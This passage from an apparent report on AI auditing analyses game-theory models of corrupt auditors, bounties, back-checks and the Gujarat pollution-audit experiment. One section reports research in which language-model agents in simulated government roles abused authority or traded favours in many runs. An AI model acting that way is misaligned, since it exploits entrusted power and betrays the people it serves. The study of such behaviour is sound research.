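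Part of this improvement comes from corrupt enforcers losing business. When nearly all harvesters are compliers, an honest enforcer earns 0.40 from each pair. A corrupt enforcer is hired only if neither harvester recognises them, so they earn about 0.17 on average. Honest enforcers therefore earn more than corrupt ones, which never happens in the basic model. But if nearly all harvesters are bribers, the same information makes honesty less profitable, because honest enforcers get no work while corrupt ones still earn a little.

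A high proportion of starts end in cooperation even when p is close to zero and harvesters almost never identify a corrupt enforcer. Nearly every enforcer then looks honest, so bribers are afraid to hire any of them. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a cheat who meets an apparently honest enforcer hires no enforcer at all.

An AI developer in that position could look for another auditor. Public knowledge of which firms write harsh reports would help a careful developer choose a good auditor, but it would also help a careless one avoid those firms. Lee and colleagues recommend letting people share information about corrupt enforcers safely and anonymously. That seems sensible, but for AI auditors the benefit depends on whether the developer gets to choose its own auditor.

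### Retraining, replacing and reassigning auditors

The formula for y* gives a rough way to compare personnel policies. In an invented example, honest auditors turn corrupt at a rate of 0.06 a year and corrupt ones reform at a rate of 0.01 a year. Without bribes, the honest share settles at 0.01 / 0.07, or 14 per cent, just below the critical 17 per cent.

Retraining helps in this model if it raises e2. Raising e2 from 0.01 to slightly more than 0.012 would bring y* above the critical share, and so would lowering e1 from 0.06 to just under 0.05. Training that only improves technical skills changes neither rate, but it may raise detection and so reduce the number of honest auditors needed.

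Lee and colleagues don't model hiring or dismissal, but the formula is easy to extend. Suppose a fraction r of auditors leave each year regardless of their conduct, and a share h of the newcomers who replace them is honest. The honest share then loses ry through departures and gains rh through arrivals, so that

y* = (e2 + rh) / (e1 + e2 + r).

If 5 per cent of auditors leave each year and 90 per cent of the newcomers are honest, y* is (0.01 + 0.045) / 0.12, or 46 per cent. Retraining alone would have to raise e2 about fivefold to reach the same figure.

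Most of this gain comes from the newcomers' honesty. Replacement raises y* only if newcomers are more honest than the profession would otherwise become. If only 10 per cent of them were honest, y* would fall from 14 to 12.5 per cent. A licensing body can check applicants' qualifications and past employers, but it can't easily observe how they will behave when a lucrative contract is at stake. It may also have few applicants to choose from, because the field is small.

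At these rates, replacement takes about six years to move the honest share halfway from 14 to 46 per cent. The share passes the critical 17 per cent after about eight months, which may matter more because complying then becomes a better strategy than cheating.

Reassigning the same auditors to different clients changes nothing in this model, because Lee and colleagues already match harvesters and enforcers at random for every engagement. The model therefore can't show whether rotation weakens the ties that form when one auditor deals with one client for years. Rotation would change y* only if it brought new people into the profession or caused existing auditors to change their conduct.

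### What if clients cannot refuse an audit?

A corrupt population recovers in the 2015 model because harvesters can stop hiring enforcers, which cuts off the bribes. Suppose instead that the law requires everyone to have one. Refusers disappear, every harvester is either a complier or a briber, and x + z = 1. Adding exploration to the earlier equation for enforcers gives

dy/dt = −2Bz · y(1 − y) − e1 · y + e2(1 − y).

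If everyone bribes, z is 1, and a corrupt enforcer earns 2B (0.4) more from every pair than an honest one. This gap no longer closes, because clients can't leave. With both switching rates at 0.002, the share of honest enforcers settles near e2/(2B), or 0.5%.

At that level, clients get a payoff about 0.29 higher from cheating than from complying, so they continue to cheat. The few clients who try complying do worse and nobody copies them, and the same happens to the few enforcers who try honesty. The corrupt outcome is therefore stable against small amounts of exploration.

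The good outcome can also survive under compulsory audits. If most auditors are honest and most developers comply at the start, few bribes change hands, and the honest share stays well above 17 per cent when auditors turn corrupt and reform at equal rates. Compulsion therefore restores the two lasting outcomes of the model without exploration, and the starting point matters again. But if honest auditors turn corrupt more than five times as often as corrupt ones reform, the good outcome eventually fails and only the corrupt one remains.

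Larger changes in personnel can still rescue a corrupt system. The table compares the long-run honest share when nobody bribes with the share when audits are compulsory and every client bribes. The last column and the replacement rates were calculated for this report from the extended equations.

| Switching and replacement | Honest share if nobody bribes | Honest share if everyone must hire and everyone bribes |
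|---|---|---|
| e1 = 0.002, e2 = 0.002 | 50% | 0.5% |
| e1 = 0.012, e2 = 0.002 | 14% | 0.5% |
| e1 = 0.06, e2 = 0.01 | 14% | 2% |
| The same, replacing 5% a year with newcomers who are 90% honest | 46% | 12% |
| The same, replacing 10% a year | 59% | 20% |

When audits are compulsory and bribery is universal, replacing 5 per cent of auditors a year leaves the honest share at 12 per cent, too low to make complying worthwhile. Replacing 10 per cent raises it to 20 per cent, which is enough for compliance to start spreading. The 5 per cent rate had looked sufficient when nobody was paying bribes.

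These comparisons assume that one unit of the model's time is a year and that auditors copy one another at the model's speed. At that speed, a constant advantage of 0.4 for corrupt auditors cuts the odds that an auditor is honest by about a third each year. If auditors copy more slowly, less replacement would be enough.

Other models support the conclusion that the option to leave matters. *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation* (Sasaki, 2015) models a group project, without bribery, in which an institution fines people who contribute nothing. If everyone must take part, intermediate fines leave two stable outcomes, full cooperation and full cheating. But if people can stay out, the same fines lead to cooperation from any starting point, because people leave a project full of cheats and return when cooperating benefits them.

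*Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019) changes the logging model so that everyone who plays must accept an umpire. It keeps the 2015 values for the benefit, the cost of cooperating, the fine and the bribe. When players have no information about individual umpires, umpires copy whoever earns most, which "will corrupt them all", and cooperation breaks down. This agrees with the calculation above, although the paper later lets players pay for information and withdraw if they dislike what they learn.

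None of this makes voluntary audits safer. In the 2015 model, nobody enforces the rules during the recovery, and Lee and colleagues warn that illegal logging may soon destroy what the forest provides. In AI, the equivalent would be developers releasing powerful models without outside checks while idle auditors slowly became more honest. The damage done in the meantime might be impossible to undo.

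Voluntary clients may also have a reason to keep paying corrupt auditors. In the model, bribers leave because two of them spend 0.4 each on fees and bribes and get nothing in return. But a favourable safety report may bring a developer customers, investors or political goodwill. If these are worth more than 0.4, a cheating developer will keep buying lenient audits even though no law requires them, and corruption can persist as it does when audits are compulsory.

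A compulsory system therefore needs some other way to remove the advantage of corrupt auditors. In the model, an expected penalty of more than 0.4 per engagement would remove it even if every client offered bribes. At switching rates of 0.002, exploration lowers this threshold only slightly, to about 0.39.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised tax compliance and evasion from a spatial evolutionary game perspective*, simulated a system in which such a cost does help. Citizens on a grid either pay tax or evade it, and each official supervises one small group. Nobody can opt out. Officials copy better-paid neighbours, and corrupt ones bear a cost for hiding their bribes. When this cost was zero, all officials remained corrupt, even in conditions where some citizens paid their taxes. Raising the cost let honest officials take over in conditions that had favoured corruption.

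In these simulations, corruption was most common when bribes were mid-sized, large enough to tempt officials but still cheap compared with the fine. Very small bribes didn't cover the cost of hiding them, so officials stayed honest. Very large ones made evasion so expensive that citizens preferred to pay their taxes, which left corrupt officials with nobody to bribe them.

A renewed audit contract is worse than any of these bribes, because making it more generous doesn't discourage the developer from cheating. The market therefore won't correct itself as Li and colleagues' tax system does when bribes become too large. Someone has to penalize auditors for leniency, and that requires supervision, which is expensive to maintain.

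## Why does corruption come back after auditors have become honest?

Corruption comes back because checking on honest auditors costs money and finds nothing, so people stop doing it. An auditor who then turns corrupt loses nothing. Lee and colleagues show in a 2019 model how this can lead to repeated cycles of honesty, neglect, corruption and renewed checking.

### The umpire model

Two randomly matched players get an umpire, who has the same role as the enforcer in the logging game. The payoffs are also the same, with a fine of 2, a bribe B of 0.2 and a fee f of 0.2.

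Nobody can play without an umpire, but a player can first pay h, set at 0.1, to learn whether the umpire is honest, and then walk away. If either player walks away, the game is off and the umpire earns nothing. This gives players four strategies:

- Trusting compliers comply and never check.
- Checking compliers pay for the information and walk away from a corrupt umpire.
- Gambling cheats don't check and hope that the umpire is corrupt.
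- Checking cheats pay for the information and walk away from an honest umpire.

Players and umpires copy those who earn more and occasionally switch strategy at random. In AI auditing, h would be what a developer, customer or government spends to check whether it can rely on an auditor, such as the cost of having a second team repeat some of the tests.

### One full cycle

If all umpires are honest, cheats pay heavy fines, so everyone complies. Players who comply and trust earn 0.3 a game, while those who comply and check earn 0.2, so players copy the trusting ones and checking disappears.

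Honest and corrupt umpires now earn the same, because nobody offers bribes and almost nobody checks. Random switching brings in a few players of the other types, and on balance corrupt umpires earn more from them than honest ones do. A corrupt umpire loses 0.4 in fees for each checking complier, but earns 0.6 more than an honest umpire from each checking cheat and 0.2 more from each gambling cheat.

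Corruption spreads slowly until cheating becomes profitable. Under the model's payoffs, checking cheats do better than trusting compliers once fewer than a third of umpires are honest. Gambling cheats do better than trusting compliers once the honest share falls below 17 per cent, the critical share from the 2015 model. When nearly every umpire is corrupt, paying to find a corrupt one wastes money, so gambling cheats take over. Once everyone cheats, each player loses 0.4 a game in fees and bribes.

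A checking complier pays 0.1 for the information, refuses to play and loses nothing more, so this strategy spreads. As it spreads, fewer games take place, which also reduces the cheats' losses. Checking compliers and gambling cheats do equally well when the cheats make up h/(f + B) of the players, or 25 per cent.

By then corrupt umpires have little work, because they earn money only when two cheats meet, which happens in one pair out of sixteen. Every pair accepts an honest umpire, so umpires start to copy the honest ones. The cheats begin to pay fines and disappear, and the remaining players are then paying to check on honest umpires.

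The table shows what an umpire earns per pair at each stage, calculated from the model's payoffs.

| Players | Honest umpire earns | Corrupt umpire earns |
|---|---|---|
| All trusting compliers | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| All gambling cheats | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 75% checking compliers, 25% gambling cheats | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| All checking compliers | 0.40 | 0 |

### How cheap checking has to be

Honesty recovers only if honest umpires earn more than corrupt ones when checking compliers and gambling cheats are in balance. An honest umpire earns 2f per pair. A corrupt one earns 2(f + B), but only from the fraction [h/(f + B)]² of pairs in which both players cheat. Honest umpires therefore do better when

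h < √(f(f + B)).

When f and B are both 0.2, the limit is about 0.28. If checking cost 0.29, cheats would make up 72.5 per cent of players in the balanced state. A corrupt umpire would then earn 0.42 per pair, compared with 0.40 for an honest one, so corruption would persist.

A larger bribe raises this limit because cheats pay the bribe, so a larger one leaves fewer of them. But a developer that rewards a lenient auditor with a renewed contract may pay nothing extra, as an earlier section explained. If the bribe is worth 0.2 to the umpire but costs the cheat nothing, the limit falls from 0.28 to about 0.14. Checking on AI auditors may therefore have to be cheaper than the original formula implies.

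Cheap checking lets honesty recover but doesn't prevent the next decline, because players still stop checking when all umpires are honest. Suppose that 5 per cent of players always checked and walked away from corrupt umpires, whatever it cost them. Lee and colleagues don't consider this case, but we can work it out from their payoffs. About one pair in ten would include a checker, and a corrupt umpire would lose 0.4 in fees from each such pair, or about 0.04 averaged over all pairs. Bribes would make up for this only if roughly 10 per cent of players were gambling cheats or 3 per cent were checking cheats. So a little checking can keep honesty profitable, as long as it continues through years when it finds nothing and corrupt auditors lose work when it exposes them.

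### Small groups of umpires

In a simulation with 50 players, 10 umpires and very little exploration, honest umpires outnumbered corrupt ones by 2.15 to 1 on average over time. Lee and colleagues also derived a formula for the case where exploration is so rare that each new strategy either spreads or dies out before the next one appears. For N umpires, the ratio of honest to corrupt is

(19N + 87) : 109.

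The formula assumes that individuals never copy anyone who earns less than they do, and that new strategies appear equally often among players and umpires. It doesn't include the fine, the bribe, the fee or the cost of checking, so a heavier fine would not lengthen the honest periods as long as checking is cheap enough for honesty to recover.

For ten umpires the ratio is 277:109, or 2.54, somewhat above the simulated 2.15 because exploration was slightly more common in the simulation than the calculation assumes. For three umpires it is 144:109, or 1.32. The umpires are almost always either all honest or all corrupt, so these ratios compare the time spent in each state. Ten umpires would all be honest about 72 per cent of the time, but three would all be honest only 57 per cent of the time and all corrupt the other 43 per cent. By the same calculation, all players would be cheating under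 corrupt umpires about 16 per cent of the time with ten umpires and 24 per cent with three.

Small groups do worse because of chance. When everyone complies and nobody checks, honest and corrupt umpires earn the same, so umpires copy one another more or less at random. In a group of N umpires, one corrupt umpire's strategy then spreads to the whole group with probability 1/N, which is one in three for three umpires and one in ten for ten.

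This result is a concern for AI, which has only a few specialised auditors. The percentages are not forecasts, though, because real auditors don't copy one another at random, and a small firm can hold to its principles even when they earn it nothing. A similar cycle occurs with a single umpire who always chooses the more profitable option, so giving all audits to one government institute wouldn't avoid the problem if its income depended on clients in the same way.

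The cycles can fade into a steady level of corruption, as they did in a larger population of 5,000 players and 1,000 umpires with more exploration and a weaker tendency to copy higher earners. Lee and colleagues admit that documented cases of regular cycles seem hard to find in real societies. They suggest that frequent exploration may damp the cycles or, more probably, that random events, delays and layers of government hide them. Either explanation may be right, but together they make the prediction of cycles hard to test.

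### Adding an outside checker

*The dynamics of corruption under an optional external supervision service* (Zhou, Belloum and colleagues, 2023) models players who can't leave a corrupt enforcer but can hire an outside checker. If the other player has bribed the enforcer, the checker exposes the bribe. The briber then pays the fine, and the enforcer must refund the complying player's fee and pay for the check.

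The enforcer keeps the bribe, however, so the penalty for corruption is small. When a check costs 0.1, a corrupt enforcer earns 0.6 from a pair with one cheat if nobody checks and 0.3 if the complier does, while an honest enforcer earns 0.4. Honesty therefore pays better only when more than two thirds of all players use the checker. If a check costs 0.5, that threshold falls to 29 per cent, because the enforcer has to pay for the more expensive check. A regulator could deter corruption equally well and more directly by fining the enforcer and keeping checks cheap.

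The outcome depends mainly on whether enforcers or players explore faster. Zhou and colleagues first set the exploration rate at 0.005 for enforcers and 0.001 for players, in a very large population. About half the enforcers ended up honest, and 99.8 per cent of players were compliers who didn't hire a checker. When they swapped the two rates, with a check costing 0.1, only about 4 per cent of enforcers were honest, but roughly 93 per cent of players still complied, including 13 per cent who paid for checks.

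Players who explore sometimes try cheating, and their bribes make corruption profitable. Enforcers who explore move the share of honest enforcers back towards one half, because Zhou and colleagues assume that honest and corrupt enforcers switch equally often. If enforcers explore faster, this easily outweighs the effect of a few bribes. If players explore faster, there are more bribes and the honest share falls, which makes cheating safer. More players then cheat and pay bribes, so the honest share falls further.

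The 2015 model had a different condition, which depended on the ratio of how often honest enforcers turned corrupt to how often corrupt ones reformed. Zhou and colleagues fix that ratio at one, so it can't affect their results. They also remove clients' option to stop hiring enforcers, which in the 2015 model ended the bribes and let a corrupt population recover. Because clients keep paying bribes without that option, honest enforcers return only if random switching is fast enough or enough players pay for checks.

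### Why half honest is a weak success

Half the enforcers are honest because the model assumes that honest and corrupt enforcers switch types equally often. The outside checker has almost no effect on this share, because only about 0.1 per cent of players use it once compliance is the norm.

Developers comply here when only half of the auditors are honest because enforcers notice every violation. If enforcers noticed only 40 per cent, as in the earlier example, half would be too few and developers would cheat. Even if nearly all developers complied, the other half of the auditors would still pass a dangerous model for a developer that didn't.

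The results are also less reliable in small markets. Zhou and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each setting with ten players and five enforcers. When enforcers explored faster, the chance that at least half of them ended up honest fell from 72.4 per cent to 38.4 per cent as the cost of a check rose from 0.1 to 0.5. When they explored more slowly, more than 94.8 per cent of runs ended with all enforcers corrupt.

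With 100 players and less exploration overall, a low checking cost could make up for slow exploration by enforcers. When a check cost 0.1, about 74 per cent of runs ended with half the enforcers honest. At 0.2, 68 per cent did, and at 0.3 or more, every run ended in complete corruption. With 1,000 players, the shares kept cycling.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that an authority could imitate faster exploration by rotating enforcers or hiring new ones, provided the replacements use a different mix of strategies from the people they replace.

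### Can the outside checker be bribed?

Zhou and colleagues assume that a cheat can't bribe the checking organisation. They explain in a footnote that there are infinitely many such organisations and the cheat doesn't know which one the other player has hired. In AI, only a few organisations have the skill to re-examine a frontier audit, and the developer would probably have to give the checker access, so the developer would know whom to influence.

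Relaxing this assumption changes the model's payoffs. If a check costs 0.1 and more than a third of checkers stay silent when they discover a bribe, corruption gives enforcers a higher payoff than honesty, even when every complier hires a checker. Adding a second inspector therefore helps only if that inspector doesn't depend on the same developers for money, access or jobs.

The assumption would be more realistic if the checker got its evidence without the developer's help. For example, an auditor could deposit its working papers with a public body as it worked, and the body could later pick some at random for review. The developer would then know that a review was possible, but not which audit it would cover or who would do it.

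### Do other models produce the same cycle?

Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2019), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers*, studied a group project in which cheats sometimes offer bribes and enforcers sometimes accept them. Enforcers contribute to the project and also pay towards punishing cheats. Other contributors avoid that extra expense, so they do better than enforcers when there are few cheats. As they replace the enforcers, cheating becomes safer and returns. As in the umpire model, nobody wants to pay for vigilance when there is little cheating.

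Liu and colleagues also found that compliers, cheats and enforcers can all keep steady shares of the population. This happens when an enforcer expects to gain more in bribes from each cheat than the cheat expects to lose to each enforcer in fines and bribes. An ordinary cash bribe can't meet that condition, because the enforcer receives only what the cheat pays. A renewed audit contract might, since it can be worth far more to the auditor than it costs the developer. If it does, steady corruption would be more likely than cycles.

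In Li and colleagues' simulated tax system, officials usually ended up either all honest or all corrupt. The outcome depended partly on how much public spending multiplied the value of the taxes paid. When the fine was low, honest officials survived only if each unit of tax produced about 2.4 units of benefit. When the fine was about 45 per cent higher, they survived at 1.75. Raising officials' legitimate fees also helped honest officials survive. Honest officials and taxpayers clustered together, which protected them from corrupt neighbours.

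Two differences from the umpire model explain why these tax simulations don't cycle. Citizens and officials only copy their neighbours, so a strategy that has died out can't return. Corrupt officials also bear the cost of hiding their corruption even when nobody offers them a bribe, so they earn less than honest officials when everyone complies. In the umpire model, honest and corrupt umpires earn the same at that point, which lets corruption return.

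An AI regulator could create a similar risk by inspecting auditors' files regularly, whether or not their clients had broken any rules. An auditor that planned to be lenient might skip tests or keep poor records, and could then be penalized even in a year when its client had followed the rules.

### Inspectors who stop inspecting

An auditor can also fail by not inspecting. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models inspectors who choose whether to inspect but never take bribes. An inspector loses 1 point by inspecting and gains 4 by catching a criminal, so inspecting is worthwhile only when more than a quarter of citizens are committing crimes.

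With infinitely many citizens and inspectors, crime and inspection rise and fall around fixed averages forever. In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies. When there are very few inspectors and crime is rare at the start, inspecting isn't worthwhile, so the inspectors soon all stop and crime slowly takes over. If more than a quarter of citizens commit crimes at first, the inspectors all start inspecting and crime dies out.

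This model has no exploration, so once every inspector has stopped, none can start again. Real inspectors could, and a scandal would give them a reason to. Ishikawa and Fontanari also warn that chance effects in the smallest simulated groups, which had only two inspectors, are too strong for a clear explanation. Still, in their model an inspectorate can fail without any dishonesty if its income depends on what it catches. The contract can prevent this by paying auditors to carry out the tests, whatever they find.

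Their simulations also suggest that very heavy and very light penalties suppress crime better than moderate ones. This would be a weak basis for policy, because the benefit of heavy penalties depends on how the model scales the speed at which people change strategy. In the model, a larger penalty makes inspectors change strategy more slowly, so crime has time to die out. Nothing suggests that fining a developer more would make its auditor change behaviour more slowly.

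### Simulations with language models

Some researchers have replaced the simple strategies of game models with language models. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had copies of GPT-4o or Mistral Large play a user, a developer and a regulator. Regulators could be strict or lenient, but the game did not include bribes. The agents tended to be less trusting and less cooperative than evolutionary game theory predicted.

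In single-round games, showing users the regulator's reputation before they decided whether to trust an AI system led GPT-4o agents towards trust, strict regulation and safe development, but trust stayed low among Mistral Large agents. Lee and colleagues call transparency the main tool against corruption. These simulations can't confirm or refute that, because the results differed between the two language models, both of which are now old.

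In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) studied corruption more directly by giving language-model agents roles such as a treasury or parliament under three invented forms of government, labelled communist, socialist and federal. A separate model searched 28,112 transcript segments for abuses, and the researchers compared its judgements with those of human readers on 200 segments.

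GPT-5 mini agents abused their authority directly or traded favours in 75 per cent of runs under the communist template and 30 per cent under the socialist one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents did so in 60 per cent of runs under the federal template, their worst, and in none under the socialist one. One small Qwen model did so in every run under all three templates. Light safeguards reduced the risk in some settings but didn't reliably prevent severe failures.

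Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the form of government matters more than the choice of model, except for models capable enough to overwhelm any structure. The results for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit the main claim reasonably well, though most of the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests only about ten runs per setting. The exception is less convincing, because the Qwen model that always failed had 4 billion parameters, and a 9-billion-parameter version did better under the socialist template.

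These agents didn't copy more successful officials over many generations, so the simulations don't test whether corruption returns in cycles. The simulations are more relevant to a developer or regulator that wants to use AI agents as auditors. Those agents would need to be tested with the same powers and pressures they would face on the job.

### Which results hold up

The most robust result is that vigilance declines when violations are rare. It appears in the umpire model, in Liu and colleagues' group project and in the inspection game, even though the last has no bribes. Regular cycles are less robust because they depend on how many people take part, how often they try new strategies and whether corruption itself reduces payoffs.

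Slow exploration by enforcers is good in Lee and colleagues' umpire model but usually bad in Zhou and colleagues' model. Lee and colleagues give a general version of their formula in which new strategies can appear at different rates among umpires and players. With ten umpires, the umpires are honest about 54 per cent of the time if new strategies appear ten times as often among them as among players, and about 87 per cent of the time if new strategies appear a tenth as often.

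The difference comes mostly from whether players can leave. When they can, checking drives corrupt umpires out of business, and honesty lasts until an umpire experiments with corruption. When they can't, corrupt enforcers keep their clients, so experimenting with honesty becomes more valuable. An AI law that requires audits but lets developers change auditors would fall between the two, and the result would depend on whether developers left auditors for being corrupt or for being strict.

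Nobody has calibrated any of these models on AI auditors. That would require several years of records on how often someone rechecked an audit, what the recheck found, and whether the auditor kept its clients afterwards.

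## Who should choose and pay the auditor, and for what?

Pollution control has records that AI auditing lacks. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. The researchers changed who chose factories' pollution auditors, who paid them and what the pay rewarded, and had engineers repeat a sample of the auditors' measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the factories polluted less.

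### Auditing in Gujarat before the experiment

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

The plants, the auditors and the regulator all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable, despite the scheme's formal safeguards. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some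 of the measurements.

The regulator gave these reports only a token review because it didn't trust them. Industry then asked the court to scrap the audits, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on them, but the court refused.

### What the experiment changed

The sample consisted of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

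- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. These back-checks measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

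Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. In the back-checks, 59 per cent of readings were over the limit. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that band, because the plant then passes without looking suspiciously clean.

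Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points. Auditors probably still made up some readings, since 39 per cent of their particle readings fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of back-check readings.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both the old and new rules simultaneously. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings across the two and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. This looks more like corruption than capture, because the firms could report violations when the rules gave them a reason to. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that changing incentives can reduce deliberate misreporting, but much weaker evidence about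 auditors who have sincerely come to share a client's views.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Part of the average effect came from a few extreme readings at plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

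The dirtiest plants responded most because they had the most reason to fear that the regulator would act on an honest audit. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, compared with more than 70 per cent for plants more than ten times over.

### Which part of the package worked?

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks together, and they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant.

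The effect of the accuracy bonus is easier to isolate because the bonus began a year later. During the first year, reported pollution fell each season at plants under the new rules, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonus started, reported pollution at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports from the other plants hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues take this as non-experimental evidence that the bonus made reports more accurate. But the number of audit firms working under the new rules also rose that year, from 18 to 27, so the bonus wasn't the only change.

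The evidence that back-checks have an effect of their own is more tentative. Late in the experiment, the engineers also back-checked some plants still audited under the old rules. Firms that had recently been back-checked became more accurate at those plants, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too.

The comparison within firms does rule out the explanation that auditors became more honest simply because they had more money. In that case, they would have reported more honestly everywhere.

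The parts probably also depend on one another. In the earlier invented example, the audit firm Tarn could expect $900,000 more in future revenue after a mild report than after a severe one. If a second team rechecks one audit in five and always recognises a false report, the penalty has to exceed $4.5 million to outweigh that revenue. Once a regulator chooses Tarn's clients and sets its fees, a mild report brings no extra work, so a much smaller penalty is enough. But under assignment without back-checks, Tarn could collect its guaranteed fee and save money by doing little testing.

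### How far this carries over to AI

Some AI audits would be easy to back-check. A second team can run the same hacking test on a saved copy of the model, which, unlike a factory's smoke, doesn't change between visits. Findings based on interviews are harder to check. If an auditor concludes that managers ignored a warning from their safety staff, a second auditor has to interview people who already know what the first one asked.

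An audit's consequences matter as much as its accuracy. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. An AI developer that faces no penalty for a bad report has less reason to change its conduct, even if the auditor is honest. Publishing the report might hurt the developer's reputation, but the experiment didn't test that.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, and a new auditor could start measuring on its first day. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where auditors need time to learn a client's business. They followed the reform for only two years, and they warn that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

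Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits from lower pollution worth about $7,300, though they call the figures far from definitive. Money raised for the study financed the central fund, so the experiment didn't test whether industry would accept a levy to pay for the fund.

### Paying for violations or for vigilance

Gujarat's bonus rewarded accuracy, so an auditor earned as much for correctly reporting a clean plant as for exposing a dirty one. A government could instead pay auditors for each violation they catch. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses an evolutionary game model to argue that such bounties would leave AI companies with low-quality auditors.

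In their model, the law requires every AI company to have a private auditor. A high-quality auditor spends money on skilled staff and new tests, which lowers its profit by 1 unit, and catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time. A low-quality auditor avoids this spending but never catches an unsafe company. The companies are racing to bring a new AI capability to market. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster that destroys its gains. If an auditor catches it, it must slow to half the speed of a safe company.

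In this model, companies learn how good their auditor is before they decide how safely to behave. Some always behave safely, some never do, and others do only when they have a high-quality auditor. As in the corruption models, auditors and companies copy those who do better, but there is no bribery.

Bova and colleagues compare two ways for a government to pay auditors. A bounty pays an auditor for catching an unsafe company. A vigilant incentive pays every auditor, and an auditor loses the payment only if it missed unsafe behaviour that it should have found. *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024), the journal version of their paper, calls bounties "adversarial incentives".

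Suppose high-quality work costs an auditor an extra $1 million and the government pays $2 million under either scheme. The table shows the auditor's profit, calculated from these amounts with the model's formulas.

| How the developer behaves | Bounty, high-quality auditor | Bounty, low-quality auditor | Vigilant incentive, high-quality auditor | Vigilant incentive, low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
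| Always unsafe | $0.2 million | $0 | −$0.28 million | $0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is high-quality | −$1 million | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
| Always safe | −$1 million | $0 | $1 million | $2 million |

A bounty for catching violations works at first. If every developer is unsafe, a high-quality auditor has a 60 per cent chance of earning $2 million. That is worth $1.2 million on average, which is more than the extra $1 million that better testing costs. Auditors therefore invest in better testing, and developers respond by behaving safely. Auditors then have no violations to catch, so they earn no bounty to cover the extra $1 million and cut their spending. Developers see this and become unsafe again. Raising the bounty to $20 million wouldn't help, because an auditor with nothing to catch would still earn nothing.

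In the simulations by Bova and colleagues, the payment is 1.2 times the cost of quality. A bounty of that size doesn't cover that cost even when every company is unsafe, since 60 per cent of 1.2 is 0.72.

Under a vigilant incentive, the government keeps paying a high-quality auditor after its client starts to comply. If the auditor cuts back on testing, a developer that was safe only because of the testing becomes unsafe, the auditor misses it, and the government takes back the payment. High-quality auditing therefore pays as long as the incentive is larger than the extra cost.

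The last row of the table shows a remaining weakness in the scheme. If developers behave safely whatever their auditor does, a low-quality auditor keeps the whole $2 million and does better than a high-quality one. Auditors can then become complacent, and unsafe behaviour can return, much as corruption did in the umpire model. This happens in the simulations too, where some auditors remain low-quality even under the vigilant scheme.

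A vigilant incentive is also slow to start. When every developer is unsafe, a high-quality auditor loses $280,000, because the formula squares the detection rate, as if the auditor had to catch two competing companies to keep its payment. A bounty does better at that stage, but in the journal version of the model, combining the two only weakened the vigilant incentive.

The argument against bounties assumes that developers can see how good their auditor is. This is realistic for AI, since the developer provides the access and can watch which tests the auditor runs. Bova and colleagues don't model hidden quality, but bounties would only partly work even if developers couldn't see it. With a $2 million bounty, high-quality auditing would pay only while more than 83 per cent of developers were unsafe. A $20 million bounty would lower that to about 8 per cent, so the government would have to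 offer large bounties and still tolerate some violations.

Bounties could also tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent violations, especially when developers are behaving well. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system can have the same effect if auditors win work by being known for catching violations. They would rather reward truthfulness, as the accuracy bonus in Gujarat did.

### What the government has to see

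A vigilant incentive works only if the government finds out about unsafe behaviour that an auditor missed. Bova and colleagues accept that this requires the government to monitor AI companies and incidents independently, but they assume in their formulas that it always finds out.

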